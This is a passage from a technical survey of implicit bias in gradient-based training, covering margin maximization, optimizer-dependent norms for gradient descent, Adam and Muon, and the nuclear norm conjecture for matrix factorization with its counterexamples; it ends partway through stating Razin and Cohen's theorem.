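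From t₀ on, gradient flow never lowers ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all parameters. This is a smoothed version of the *normalized margin*, the smallest score divided by ‖θ‖^L. The two differ by at most ln N/‖θ‖^L for N examples, and this difference vanishes because the parameters grow without limit. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST and found that the normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but it rose slowly with a constant learning rate. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin after 10,000 epochs was about 0.0012, nearly seven times larger than with the constant rate.

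The margin can keep rising without converging to its maximum. Lyu and Li proved that every limit of the direction of θ is the direction of a *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point* of the problem of minimizing ‖θ‖² with all scores at least 1. A KKT point is the constrained counterpart of a point where the gradient vanishes. At such a point, θ is a sum of the gradients of the scores with non-negative coefficients, and the coefficient is zero for any example whose score is above 1. Every minimum of this problem is a KKT point. For a linear classifier, every KKT point is also a minimum because the problem is convex, but for a network it may not be.

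Lyu and Li also showed that, for smooth networks, the limit is exactly the maximum-margin solution for a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output, computed at that limit. We must already know where training ends to set up this linear problem, so it does not help us predict the outcome.

### Limits that are not even local optima

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives simple cases where the KKT point isn't even a local minimum of the norm. One is a diagonal network, which computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, trained from a = b = (1, 0) on the single example (1, 2) with label +1. Because a₂ and b₂ are both zero, their gradients are also zero, so only a₁ and b₁ grow. After rescaling to a score of 1, the limit is again a = b = (1, 0), with squared norm 2.

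For a small ε, the parameters a = b = (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) also have a score of (1 − ε) + 2·(ε/2) = 1, but their squared norm is 2 − ε. So parameters arbitrarily close to the limit can have the same score and a smaller norm. The linear predictor that training reaches, (1, 0), doesn't minimize the ℓ1 norm either, because (0, 0.5) has a score of 1 with half the norm.

This counterexample depends on a special initialization. If a₂ and b₂ start at the same positive value, however small, the second pair grows faster than the first and eventually dominates. Vardi and colleagues proved more generally that, for two-layer linear networks without shared weights, the limit is a global optimum if none of its hidden units has zero weights. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, the limit is always a global optimum.

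Their counterexample for ReLU networks occurs with a fixed positive probability under standard random initialization. A network with two hidden units, v₁·max(0, w₁·x) + v₂·max(0, w₂·x), is trained on the inputs (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labeled +1. Suppose that at initialization the first unit is active on both inputs, the second is active on neither, and v₁ is positive. The second unit's gradient is then always zero, so the unit never changes. After rescaling, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, with the second unit at zero and a squared norm of 8.

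The limit isn't a local minimum, because a small change to the second unit allows a smaller norm. Setting v₂ = δ and giving w₂ length δ in the direction of the first input adds 2δ² to the squared norm. It also raises the first input's score by about 1.03δ², so w₁ can tilt toward the second input and shrink, which reduces the squared norm by about 4.1δ². The limit still satisfies the KKT conditions because they concern only effects proportional to δ, and both changes to the squared norm are proportional to δ².

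The trained network has squared norm 8, but a network in which each unit handles one input needs only about 3.9. For inputs (1, h) and (−1, h), the trained network has squared norm 2/h, while two specialized units need less than 4, so the ratio grows without bound as h shrinks. This rules out even the approximate claim that training comes within a constant factor of the smallest parameter norm. The counterexample still holds after small changes to the inputs.

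The claim can still fail when inactive units are excluded. If every hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights receives a non-zero input on every example, the limit is a local optimum but may not be a global one. With shared weights, as in a convolutional network, the limit may not even be a local optimum. Symmetry alone can make the claim fail for diagonal networks of three or more layers. If the input is (1, 1) and all weights start at 1, the two coordinates stay equal forever. With three layers, the solution with equal coordinates has a squared norm of 3.78 at margin 1, while a solution with a single active coordinate has 3.

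Initialization can affect the trained classifier even when the limit of training doesn't depend on it. For diagonal classifiers with k layers, Vardi's survey reports that the limit maximizes the margin in the ℓp quasi-norm with p = 2/k, which favors sparse weights. But if training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, and the initialization is large for that level of loss, the Euclidean norm describes the result instead.

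### Other optimizers, other norms

For linear classifiers, the norm that training implicitly minimizes depends predictably on the optimizer. Steepest descent in a given norm takes whichever step of a fixed length, measured in that norm, lowers the loss fastest. This is gradient descent in the Euclidean norm and sign descent in the ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute value among the weights). In the ℓ1 norm, it changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

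To see why such a method maximizes the margin in its own norm, let γ be the largest margin that any w attains in that norm, and let the loss be the average of e^(−q).

1. Some direction of norm 1 raises every score by at least γ per unit of distance, so moving along it shrinks the loss at a relative rate of at least γ. The steepest direction does at least as well.
2. After a total distance S, the loss is at most a constant times e^(−γS). The smallest score is therefore at least γS minus a constant.
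3. The norm of the weights is at most S plus a constant, so the margin is at least (γS − c)/(S + c′), which tends to γ as S grows.

This explains the difference from regression, where steepest descent need not minimize its own norm because S stays finite and the constants still affect the result. The argument assumes small steps. Larger steps add a correction proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes.

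The total step length S also explains the rates. Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient vanishes, so S grows only as log t. If step t has length 1/√t regardless of the gradient's size, S grows as √t. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved a corresponding rate for more than two classes, where the weights form a matrix. Their theorem covers both entrywise norms and Schatten norms.

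One case is *spectral descent*, which is steepest descent in the spectral norm (the largest singular value). If the gradient has singular values 3 and 1, spectral descent replaces both with 1 and takes a step of the chosen length. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, does something similar to a running average of the gradients, usually approximately. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), work from 2025 established that Muon with exact orthogonalization also maximizes the spectral margin. The paper itself is about how Muon can lose this bias and favor the Frobenius norm instead.

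Maximizing the spectral-norm margin does not favor low rank, because the smaller singular values can grow to match the largest without increasing the norm. Likewise, maximizing the ℓ∞ margin favors weights of equal size over sparse ones.

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. In the one-example case, the numerator and denominator both scale with the size of the input coordinate, so every weight moves by the same amount and the direction is (1, 1). *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam maximizes the ℓ∞ margin on any linearly separable two-class dataset. The proof assumes that every entry of the gradient is non-zero at the start, that the step sizes shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and that the average of the gradient has a memory no longer than that of the average of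 its square. Fan and colleagues obtained the same norm for several classes.

| Optimizer (all examples in every step) | Norm whose margin it maximizes | Step size | Gap to the largest margin after t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | small constant | 1/log t |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | t^(−1/2) | (log t + n)/t^(1/2) |
| Spectral descent | spectral | t^(−1/2) | (log t + n)/t^(1/2) |
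| Adam without the constant ε | ℓ∞ | t^(−2/3) | log t/t^(1/3) |

The gaps leave out constant factors, and n is the number of examples.

In practice Adam adds a small constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, to the denominator of its update. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent, so in the limit it maximizes the Euclidean margin. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes. With step sizes proportional to t^(−1/2), the updates come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (ln 1/ε)², or about 340 times an unknown constant for the default ε. The classifier still nearly maximizes the ℓ∞ margin at that time. Getting measurably closer to the Euclidean optimum takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent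 the paper does not determine. For a small ε, the ℓ∞ norm therefore describes Adam over a long stretch of training, although in the limit the Euclidean norm does.

### Does the claim survive a change of norm?

If we name the optimizer in advance, we can use the claim to make checkable predictions without running the training. For the example (1, 2), the smallest weights with a score of 1 are (0.2, 0.4) in the Euclidean norm, which we use for gradient descent, and (1/3, 1/3) in the ℓ∞ norm, which we use for sign descent. These weights give the new input (−3, 2) scores of 0.2 and −0.33, so the two optimizers should assign it to different classes. In this version of the claim, R may depend on the optimizer but not on the data.

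Sometimes more than one solution minimizes the norm. If the only example is (1, 0), every w = (1, b) with b between −1 and 1 has the same ℓ∞ norm and score. The theorems then guarantee that the margin converges to its maximum, but they do not determine b.

If we may choose the norm after seeing the result, every separating direction minimizes some norm. The claim is then as empty as it was with the 0-or-1 penalty, even though R must now be a norm. For any w that separates the data, we can define a norm whose unit ball is the smallest convex set containing w, −w and a small ball around the origin. If this inner ball is small enough, w alone has the largest margin in this norm, and steepest descent in this norm would find its direction.

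For some optimizers, no known rule gives the norm in advance, or the rule involves the data. Soudry and colleagues note that the limit direction of AdaGrad, an adaptive method, can depend on the starting point and the step size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using a single example per step, converges to the Euclidean maximum margin instead of the ℓ∞ one. For general datasets, the paper analyzes a simplified algorithm that stands in for Adam with a very long memory of squared gradients. That algorithm maximizes the margin in a norm of the form √(wᵀAw), where the matrix A solves an equation that involves the training data. We can compute A without training, so the description isn't circular, but the norm changes with the dataset. By contrast, Signum, a version of sign descent with momentum, maximizes the ℓ∞ margin for any batch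 size.

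## Matrix factorization and the nuclear norm conjecture

In a diagonal network each hidden unit reads one input number. If every layer is instead a full matrix, the network computes a product of matrices. Researchers have studied this model mainly on *matrix completion*, the task of filling in an unknown matrix W\* from some of its entries. In film recommendation, for instance, the rows are users, the columns are films and the known entries are ratings. *Matrix sensing* is a more general task where each measurement is a weighted sum of entries, y_i = ⟨A_i, W\*⟩, and the matrix A_i holds the weights. The known entries or measurements are the training data, and the error on the unseen entries is the test error.

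The matrix completion with the lowest rank can differ from the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has first row (1, 2) and second row (2, b), where b is unknown, so every b fits the data. With b = 4, the second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank 1. Its singular values are 5 and 0, and its nuclear norm is 5. With b = 1, the matrix has rank 2, but its singular values are 3 and 1, so its nuclear norm is 4, the smallest possible for any b.

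With more data, the zero-loss matrices with the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm usually coincide. If W\* has low rank and there are enough suitable measurements, the zero-loss matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is W\* itself. Minimizing the nuclear norm is also a convex problem, unlike minimizing the rank, so it became a standard method for recovering low-rank matrices.

A *matrix factorization* of depth L represents a matrix W as a product W_L···W_1. Gradient descent trains the factors from small initial values. In the work discussed here, the inner dimensions are large enough for the product to equal any matrix, so any preference for low rank must come from the training.

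### The conjecture and the evidence for it

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied depth 2 in the symmetric form W = UUᵀ. Such a W is *positive semidefinite* (it has no negative eigenvalues), so its nuclear norm equals its trace. The symmetric form also covers a general product UVᵀ, because stacking U on top of V and multiplying the result by its transpose gives a larger symmetric matrix with UVᵀ as its upper right block.

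"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" considers gradient flow run to the end from any full-rank starting matrix scaled by α. It conjectures that if the endpoints converge to a zero-loss matrix as α shrinks to zero, that matrix has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite zero-loss matrices.

Their first experiments used 300 random measurements of 50×50 matrices of rank 2, although a symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries. Gradient descent from near zero reconstructed the matrix well even when U had 50 columns. With only 25 measurements, reconstruction was impossible, but the solutions still had a low nuclear norm.

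"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" compares three solutions on MovieLens 100K, a set of about 100,000 film ratings. The solution that fits the ratings with the smallest nuclear norm has a norm of 8,391 and a test error of 0.288. Gradient descent on the factors reached a norm of 8,876 and an error of 0.263, while gradient descent directly on the entries of W reached 20,912 and 1.000. The factorization therefore had a lower test error than the nuclear norm minimizer, although its nuclear norm was 6% higher. The paper reports similar gaps in some simulations and attributes them to the nonzero start, to numerical error, or possibly to a weakness in the conjecture.

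The experiments also included a systematic search of small problems, which covered every valid pattern of four observations in a 3×3 symmetric matrix and filled each with all combinations of ten values, for a total of 150,000 problems. Among those with a positive semidefinite completion, nearly all the solutions from small initializations had a nuclear norm close to the minimum, and the largest deviation was within numerical error.

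### The proof for commuting measurements

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture when training starts at αI, with I the identity matrix, and the measurement matrices commute, meaning that A_iA_j = A_jA_i for every pair. The parametrization UUᵀ is not commuting in the sense used for diagonal networks, but when the measurement matrices commute, training only makes updates whose order doesn't matter.

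1. Under gradient flow, W(t) = α·exp(2S), where S = Σ s_iA_i and s_i is minus the accumulated error on measurement i. An eigenvalue λ of S gives W the eigenvalue α·e^(2λ).
2. As α shrinks, an eigenvalue of W can stay positive only if 2λ/ln(1/α) tends to 1. For the eigenvalues that vanish, the limit of this ratio is at most 1. Let B be S multiplied by 2/ln(1/α). In the limit, B has eigenvalue 1 in the directions that W uses, and no eigenvalue above 1.
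3. B is a weighted sum of the A_i, so ⟨B, W′⟩ is the same for every zero-loss matrix W′. For the trained W it equals the trace. For any other positive semidefinite W′ it is at most the trace. No zero-loss W′ therefore has a smaller trace, or a smaller nuclear norm, than W.

If all the A_i are diagonal, the problem reduces to a diagonal network with non-negative weights, and the nuclear norm becomes the ℓ1 norm.

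The theorem generally does not cover matrix completion. In the 2×2 example, the matrix that picks out the upper left entry does not commute with the one that picks out the off-diagonal entries, so the order of the updates matters. Gunasekar and colleagues noted that a sufficiently erratic sequence of errors could therefore bring W close to almost any positive semidefinite matrix. They expected the errors in real training to change too smoothly for this to happen, and their simulations supported this.

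Li, Ma and Zhang (2018) further supported the conjecture by proving that gradient flow on the factors recovers W\* under a restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that such a result cannot show whether gradient flow minimizes the nuclear norm or the rank, because it covers only problems where the two have the same minimizer.

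### How depth changes the growth of singular values

Arora and colleagues examined how W changes during training. The basic effect appears when W is a single number w and all L factors have the same value a, so that w = a^L. Let f be the loss as a function of w. Each factor moves at speed −f′(w)·a^(L−1), and w moves at L·a^(L−1) times that speed, so

dw/dt = −L·w^(2−2/L)·f′(w).

For matrices, they assumed a balanced start, in which W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for neighboring factors. Small random starts satisfy this approximately. If σ_r is a singular value of W, and u_r and v_r are its singular vectors, then

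dσ_r/dt = −L·σ_r^(2−2/L)·u_rᵀ∇f(W)v_r.

The last factor, u_rᵀ∇f(W)v_r, is the derivative of the loss with respect to σ_r. The power of σ_r comes from the factorization. At depth 1 the power is zero, so a component's growth rate depends only on this derivative. At depth 2 the rate is also proportional to σ_r, so a larger component grows faster than a smaller one with the same derivative. The power rises toward 2 with depth, which widens the difference.

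For a single measurement, the equations have an explicit solution once the singular vectors stop rotating, because the ratio of the pulls on any two components is then constant. Suppose two singular values start at 0.001 and the pull on the second is half the pull on the first.

| Depth L | Power of σ | Speed at σ = 1 relative to σ = 0.01, same pull | Second singular value when the first reaches 1 |
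|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 464 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 | 0.0038 |

At depth 3, the second singular value cannot exceed 0.008, however large the first becomes. The limit is 0.004 at depth 4, and there is no limit at depth 2.

Arora and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries of a random 100×100 matrix of rank 5, and again on 10,000 MovieLens ratings. The singular values stayed near zero and then rose quickly, more abruptly at depth 3 than at depth 2. The singular vectors of W also lined up with those of the gradient, as the theory predicts for singular vectors that have stopped moving.

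### Where the nuclear norm fails in experiments

To test the conjecture, Arora and colleagues needed problems where the lowest-rank solution differs from the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which happens when there are too few observations for nuclear norm minimization to recover the matrix. They generated random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 and varied the number of known entries. They trained full-dimensional factorizations of depths 2, 3 and 4 with a learning rate of 0.001 and random starting entries with standard deviation 0.001. For each problem, they also computed the zero-loss matrix with the smallest nuclear norm and compared it with the trained factorizations on reconstruction error, nuclear norm and effective rank (a smooth count of the significant singular values).

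With many known entries, training at every depth ended at the nuclear norm minimizer, which was also the true matrix. With few known entries, training at every depth ended at a matrix with a higher nuclear norm, a lower effective rank, and a smaller reconstruction error than the minimizer. These differences were larger at depth 3 than at depth 2, and depths 3 and 4 gave indistinguishable results.

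The conjecture concerns the limit as α goes to zero, so a failure at finite α doesn't refute it. The experiments therefore also used smaller learning rates and smaller initializations. Reducing the learning rate made no noticeable difference. Halving and quartering the standard deviation of the initialization left the depth 3 results unchanged but moved the depth 2 results further toward low rank. If the conjecture were right, a smaller initialization should have brought depth 2 closer to the nuclear norm minimizer, so this trend is stronger evidence against the conjecture than the gap itself.

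A natural repair was to replace the nuclear norm with a Schatten-p quasi-norm whose p falls as depth rises, since a smaller p approximates rank more closely. Arora and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to doubt this. They extended the theorem on commuting measurements to every depth, showing that in that setting deeper factorizations also end at a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. They then constructed commuting measurements for which training ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0. Adding ε to the entries (1, 2) and (2, 1) of this matrix keeps the loss at zero and changes the singular values 1 and 1 to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The nuclear norm is still 2, but every Schatten-p quasi-norm with p below 1 falls, so training did not minimize any of them. For p = 1/2 and ε = 0.5, the quasi-norm drops from 4 to 3.73.

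Therefore, no Schatten quasi-norm with p below 1 can describe deep factorizations in general. Rank minimization doesn't describe training in this problem either. Because the measurements are linear, ε = 1 also gives zero loss, and the resulting matrix has rank 1, but training reaches a matrix of rank 2.

The theorem thus suggested that training minimizes the nuclear norm at every depth, but in the experiments the solution changed with depth. Arora and colleagues concluded that a single norm or quasi-norm might not be enough, and that describing the implicit bias might require following the whole course of training. They had not refuted the conjecture, because their evidence at depth 2 came from simulations at finite scales.

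### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) studied depth-2 factorization in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They showed that, under certain conditions, gradient flow on W = UUᵀ from an infinitely small start follows the same path as *Greedy Low-Rank Learning*, their algorithm for minimizing a convex loss f.

1. Start with W = 0, which has rank 0.
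2. Compute the negative gradient −∇f(W) and its largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is not positive, stop, because no positive semidefinite matrix has a lower loss.
3. Otherwise, take the corresponding unit eigenvector u and append the column √ε·u to U, with ε very small. This raises the rank by one. Of all the unit vectors one could add, u lowers the loss fastest.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until it reaches a stationary point, then return to step 2.

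Step 3 imitates gradient flow near a stationary point. Close to zero, the gradient is almost constant, so U(t) is approximately e^(−t∇f(0))·U(0). The component of U along each eigenvector of −∇f(0) then grows exponentially at its own rate. If the initialization is small enough, the component along the leading eigenvector outgrows the others before W is large enough to change the gradient. The initialization mainly affects how long this takes.

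The simplest example is a fully observed problem, where f is half the squared distance between W and a known target. Suppose that the target has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and that W starts at α times the identity, with α = 10⁻⁶. Each eigenvalue σ of W then evolves separately according to dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ), where μ is its target. The solution is

σ(t) = αμ/(α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt)).

The first eigenvalue rises at about t = ln(10⁶)/4 ≈ 3.5 and the second at about t = ln(10⁶)/2 ≈ 6.9.

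| Time | Eigenvalue with target 2 | Eigenvalue with target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The algorithm produces the same sequence. At W = 0 the negative gradient equals the target, so the algorithm adds the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 and optimizes until it has fitted that component. The remaining negative gradient has eigenvalues 0 and 1, so the algorithm adds the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, fits that component, and stops.

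The separation between the phases depends on α. If the eigenvalues started at 10⁻³, the second would already be 0.41 when the first reached 1.99, so W would no longer be close to rank 1 by the time its first component was fitted.

### When the equivalence holds

Li and colleagues proved the equivalence in parts, each with its own assumptions. For the first phase, the largest eigenvalue μ₁ of −∇f(0) must be positive and larger than the second, μ₂. The starting matrices must shrink to zero while keeping a fixed minimum share of their size along the eigenvector for μ₁. Gradient flow, shifted in time, then converges to the path of the algorithm. The error is at most a constant times the size of the starting matrix raised to the power (μ₁ − μ₂)/(3μ₁ − μ₂), so convergence is slow when the gap between the eigenvalues is small.

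If the first phase ends at a matrix that minimizes f, gradient flow ends there too. This part assumes that f is analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series), as squared error is, and that the path stays bounded.

For the later phases, the theorem assumes that each phase ends at a local minimum among matrices of its rank, that the negative gradient there has a unique largest eigenvalue, and that gradient flow arrives with enough weight along the corresponding eigenvector. Li and colleagues expected these conditions to hold in typical problems but did not prove it. They supported the claim with simulations on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed, in which gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely from smaller initializations.

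The conditions can fail in a very small problem. Suppose that we observe only the diagonal entries, 2 and 1, of a 2×2 symmetric matrix. Gradient flow then changes only the lengths of the rows of U, so the angle θ between them stays fixed, and the off-diagonal entry of W ends at √2·cos θ, however small the initialization. If U starts as a multiple of the identity, θ is 90 degrees and W ends with rank 2, but if the rows start parallel, W ends with rank 1. The algorithm's first phase ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0, which isn't a local minimum among rank-1 matrices, so the theorem on later phases doesn't apply. The nuclear norm conjecture holds here but doesn't determine which solution gradient flow reaches, because every positive semidefinite solution has nuclear norm 3.

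### The counterexample

Li and colleagues needed only the first-phase result to refute the conjecture. They looked for a completion problem with a rank-1 solution whose nuclear norm is much larger than necessary. Their Example 5.9 is a symmetric 4×4 matrix with three known entries and their mirror images. Entry (1, 3) is 1, and entries (1, 4) and (2, 3) are R, with R > 1.

Its upper right block has first row (1, R) and second row (R, unknown). For R = 2, this block is the 2×2 completion problem from the beginning of the section, and completing the larger matrix is the symmetric form of training a product UVᵀ on that problem.

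Two completions matter:

- The rank-1 completion is the product of the vector (1, R, 1, R) with its own transpose. Its trace, and so its nuclear norm, is 2R² + 2. The unknown entry in the upper right block is R².
- The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has rows (R, 1, 1, R), (1, R, R, 1), (1, R, R, 1) and (R, 1, 1, R). It has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4R, and the unknown entry is 1. No completion can have a smaller trace, because a positive semidefinite matrix with R in positions (1, 4) and (2, 3) needs diagonal entries that sum to at least 2R for each of the two pairs.

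With R = 100, the nuclear norms are 20,002 and 400.

The algorithm's first phase keeps W in the form of a vector (x, y, x, y) times its transpose, so it reduces to gradient flow on x and y with the loss ½(x² − 1)² + (xy − R)². The only stationary points are (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). The loss falls from its value at (0, 0), so the path can't return there, and the other two points both give the rank-1 completion. That matrix has zero loss, so gradient flow from an infinitely small start also ends there. The limit exists and fits the data, as the conjecture requires, but another completion has a smaller nuclear norm. Earlier in 2020, Razin and Cohen had challenged the conjecture with a problem in which every norm grows without limit, so training has no endpoint to which the conjecture could apply.

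The larger R is, the smaller the start must be. The two largest eigenvalues of −∇f(0) always differ by exactly 1. For R = 2 they are 2.56 and 1.56, so by the time the leading component has grown a millionfold from a generic start, the second has grown less than half a percent as much. For R = 100 they are 100.5 and 99.5, and at the same point the second component has grown 87% as much as the first. To hold it to 1%, the leading component would have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰¹, so no computer experiment at ordinary precision would show the solution with nuclear norm 20,002 from a generic start. The counterexample with R = 2 has a smaller gap, with nuclear norms of 10 and 8, but ordinary simulations can reach its limit. The systematic search by Gunasekar and colleagues could not have found either counterexample, because it covered only 3×3 matrices.

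Depth reduces this sensitivity. Li and colleagues studied problems that a rank-1 matrix solves, starting training from α times the identity. When training comes closest to the solution, the size of the other components is roughly α^(1−μ₂/μ₁) at depth 2 and proportional to α at depth 3 or more. In their 20×20 test problem, μ₁ was 6.23 and μ₂ was 5.41, so with α = 10⁻⁶ the depth-2 formula gives about 0.16. This difference between depths explains why Arora and colleagues found that a smaller initialization changed the results at depth 2 but not at depth 3.

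### An algorithm in place of a penalty

Where its conditions hold, Greedy Low-Rank Learning describes training exactly in the limit. It isn't a penalty function, though, because we can't use it to compare two zero-loss matrices directly. To find its output for a new dataset, we have to run its phases in order, and each phase is a gradient descent.

The algorithm simplifies the problem because its result no longer depends on the random start. It also takes less compute. Li and colleagues found that a rank-1 start along the leading eigenvector stayed far closer to the limiting path than a random start of the same size. But the algorithm is greedy. It adds components until the loss cannot fall further, without checking whether a different matrix of lower rank would also fit. Example 5.9 rules out the nuclear norm but leaves open whether some other function, such as rank, describes the endpoint.

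*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) examined which entries are observed as well as how many. In its experiments, whether low rank or low nuclear norm described the solution depended on connectivity, roughly whether shared rows and columns link all the observed entries. The small examples above fit this pattern. The nuclear norm claim holds for the two diagonal entries, which share no row or column. In the 2×2 problem, the three known entries are linked, and training tends toward the rank-1 completion.

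*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) solved the fully observed problem for more general starting matrices than multiples of the identity. If the starting matrix satisfies an invertibility condition and its scale is small enough, the components still appear one by one, and W passes close to the best approximation of the target at each successive rank. This removes the worked example's assumption about the starting matrix. However, the fully observed problem has only one zero-loss solution, so the result describes the path of training and not how training chooses among solutions.

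The greedy description also fails for some linear networks. According to *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), Pesme and Flammarion showed in 2023 that it does not extend to diagonal networks, where training from a very small initialization ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The paper leaves open whether its technique for diagonal networks extends to matrix factorization. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a review of sparse recovery and its links to deep learning, reports that basic problems about fully connected linear networks remain unsolved.

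All these results concern gradient descent or gradient flow. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) points out the same restriction in earlier work on low-rank bias. In the symmetric model, multiplying U on the right by a rotation leaves W = UUᵀ unchanged. Rotating the initial U this way does not change the path of W under gradient flow, but it can under Adam, which rescales each entry of U separately. A rule that predicts the endpoint from the loss on W alone, such as Greedy Low-Rank Learning, therefore needs a new justification for Adam.

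## A two-by-two matrix problem in which every norm grows

Arora and colleagues ruled out the Schatten quasi-norms with p below 1 as descriptions of deep matrix factorization, and Li, Luo and Lyu ruled out the nuclear norm at depth 2 with a counterexample. These results left open whether some other norm could describe the training. Razin and Cohen ruled out every norm with one matrix completion problem small enough to solve by hand.

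### The problem

The matrix has first row (a, 1) and second row (1, 0). The entries 1, 1 and 0 are the training data and a is unknown, so every value of a gives zero loss.

Every solution has determinant a·0 − 1·1 = −1. Since this is nonzero, every solution has rank 2. The absolute value of the determinant equals the product of the singular values, so the two singular values of a solution multiply to 1. They are (√(a² + 4) + |a|)/2 and (√(a² + 4) − |a|)/2. As |a| grows, the first increases without limit and the second shrinks toward 0.

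The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, √(a² + 4), which is smallest at a = 0. The Schatten-1/2 quasi-norm is exactly 2 larger, so it is also smallest at a = 0. Razin and Cohen proved that every Schatten-p norm and quasi-norm is minimized only at a = 0.

For other norms, write the solution as aE + F, where E has a single 1 in the top left corner and F holds the two known ones. The triangle inequality gives

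‖aE + F‖ ≥ |a|·‖E‖ − ‖F‖.

For a quasi-norm, the first term on the right is divided by a constant. Either way, the right side grows without limit as |a| grows, so for each norm or quasi-norm, the values of a that come close to minimizing it lie in a bounded interval. The minimum need not be at a = 0. For example, the norm |w₁₁ − 5w₁₂| + |w₁₂| + |w₂₁| + |w₂₂| is smallest at a = 5.

Rank behaves in the opposite way. Razin and Cohen measured it with the *effective rank*, which comes from signal processing. To compute it, divide the singular values by their sum, so that they form a probability distribution ρ₁, ρ₂, …, and take the exponential of its entropy:

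effective rank = exp(−Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ).

The effective rank is 1 for a matrix with one nonzero singular value and n for a matrix with n equal singular values. At a = 0 both singular values are 1, so the distribution is (1/2, 1/2), the entropy is ln 2 and the effective rank is 2. At a = 10 the distribution is about (0.990, 0.010), the entropy is 0.055 and the effective rank is 1.06.

| a | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
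|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.099 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The smaller singular value is also the Frobenius distance from the solution to the nearest matrix of rank 1. No solution has rank 1, but this distance can be made as small as we like by increasing a. Minimizing a norm in this problem requires a to stay bounded, while approaching rank 1 requires a to grow. Whether a stays bounded or grows during training therefore shows which of the two training favors.

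### Why the determinant keeps its sign

Like the singular value equations of Arora and colleagues, the proof assumes gradient flow on a product of L factors that start balanced. Gradient flow keeps the difference between W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} and W_jW_jᵀ constant, so factors that start balanced stay balanced. The factors then share the same singular values, which are the L-th roots of the singular values of the product.

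A product of two numbers, w = uv, shows why balance matters. Suppose the target is −1. From the balanced start u = v = 0.1, the two numbers stay equal, so w = u² can shrink toward 0 but can't become negative. From u = 0.1 and v = 1, the difference u² − v² stays at −0.99. When u reaches 0, v is still about 0.995, so u becomes negative and w continues to −1.

In the equations of Arora and colleagues, each singular value σ of the product matrix changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/L). At depth 2 the rate is proportional to σ itself, so σ equals its starting value times an exponential, which is never zero. At greater depths the power is above 1, so a small singular value shrinks even more slowly. The determinant could change sign only if a singular value reached zero, so a product that starts with a positive determinant keeps a positive determinant.

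Every solution has determinant −1, so such a run can't reach any of them. Let r be the current bottom right entry and q and q′ the off-diagonal entries. A positive determinant means that a·r > q·q′. As training fits the data, q and q′ approach 1 and r approaches 0, so |a| must exceed roughly 1/|r|, which grows without limit. To make this exact, let ℓ be half the sum of the squared errors. Each known entry is then within √(2ℓ) of its target, and whenever √(2ℓ) is below 1,

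|a| > (1 − √(2ℓ))²/√(2ℓ).

The growth is slow. At depth 2, from a start at α times the identity, the matrix stays symmetric, and its entries obey

da/dt = 2q(1 − q), dq/dt = r(1 − 2q) + a(1 − q), dr/dt = 2q(1 − q) − 2r².

Once a is large, r stays close to 1/a and 1 − q stays close to 1/a². Then a grows at a rate of about 2/a², so a is roughly the cube root of 6t. It reaches 10 at t ≈ 170 and 100 at t ≈ 170,000.

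### The theorem

Theorem 1 of Razin and Cohen covers every depth L of 2 or more. If training is gradient flow from a balanced start with a positive determinant, then for every norm or quasi-norm there are positive constants A and B such that, at every time t,

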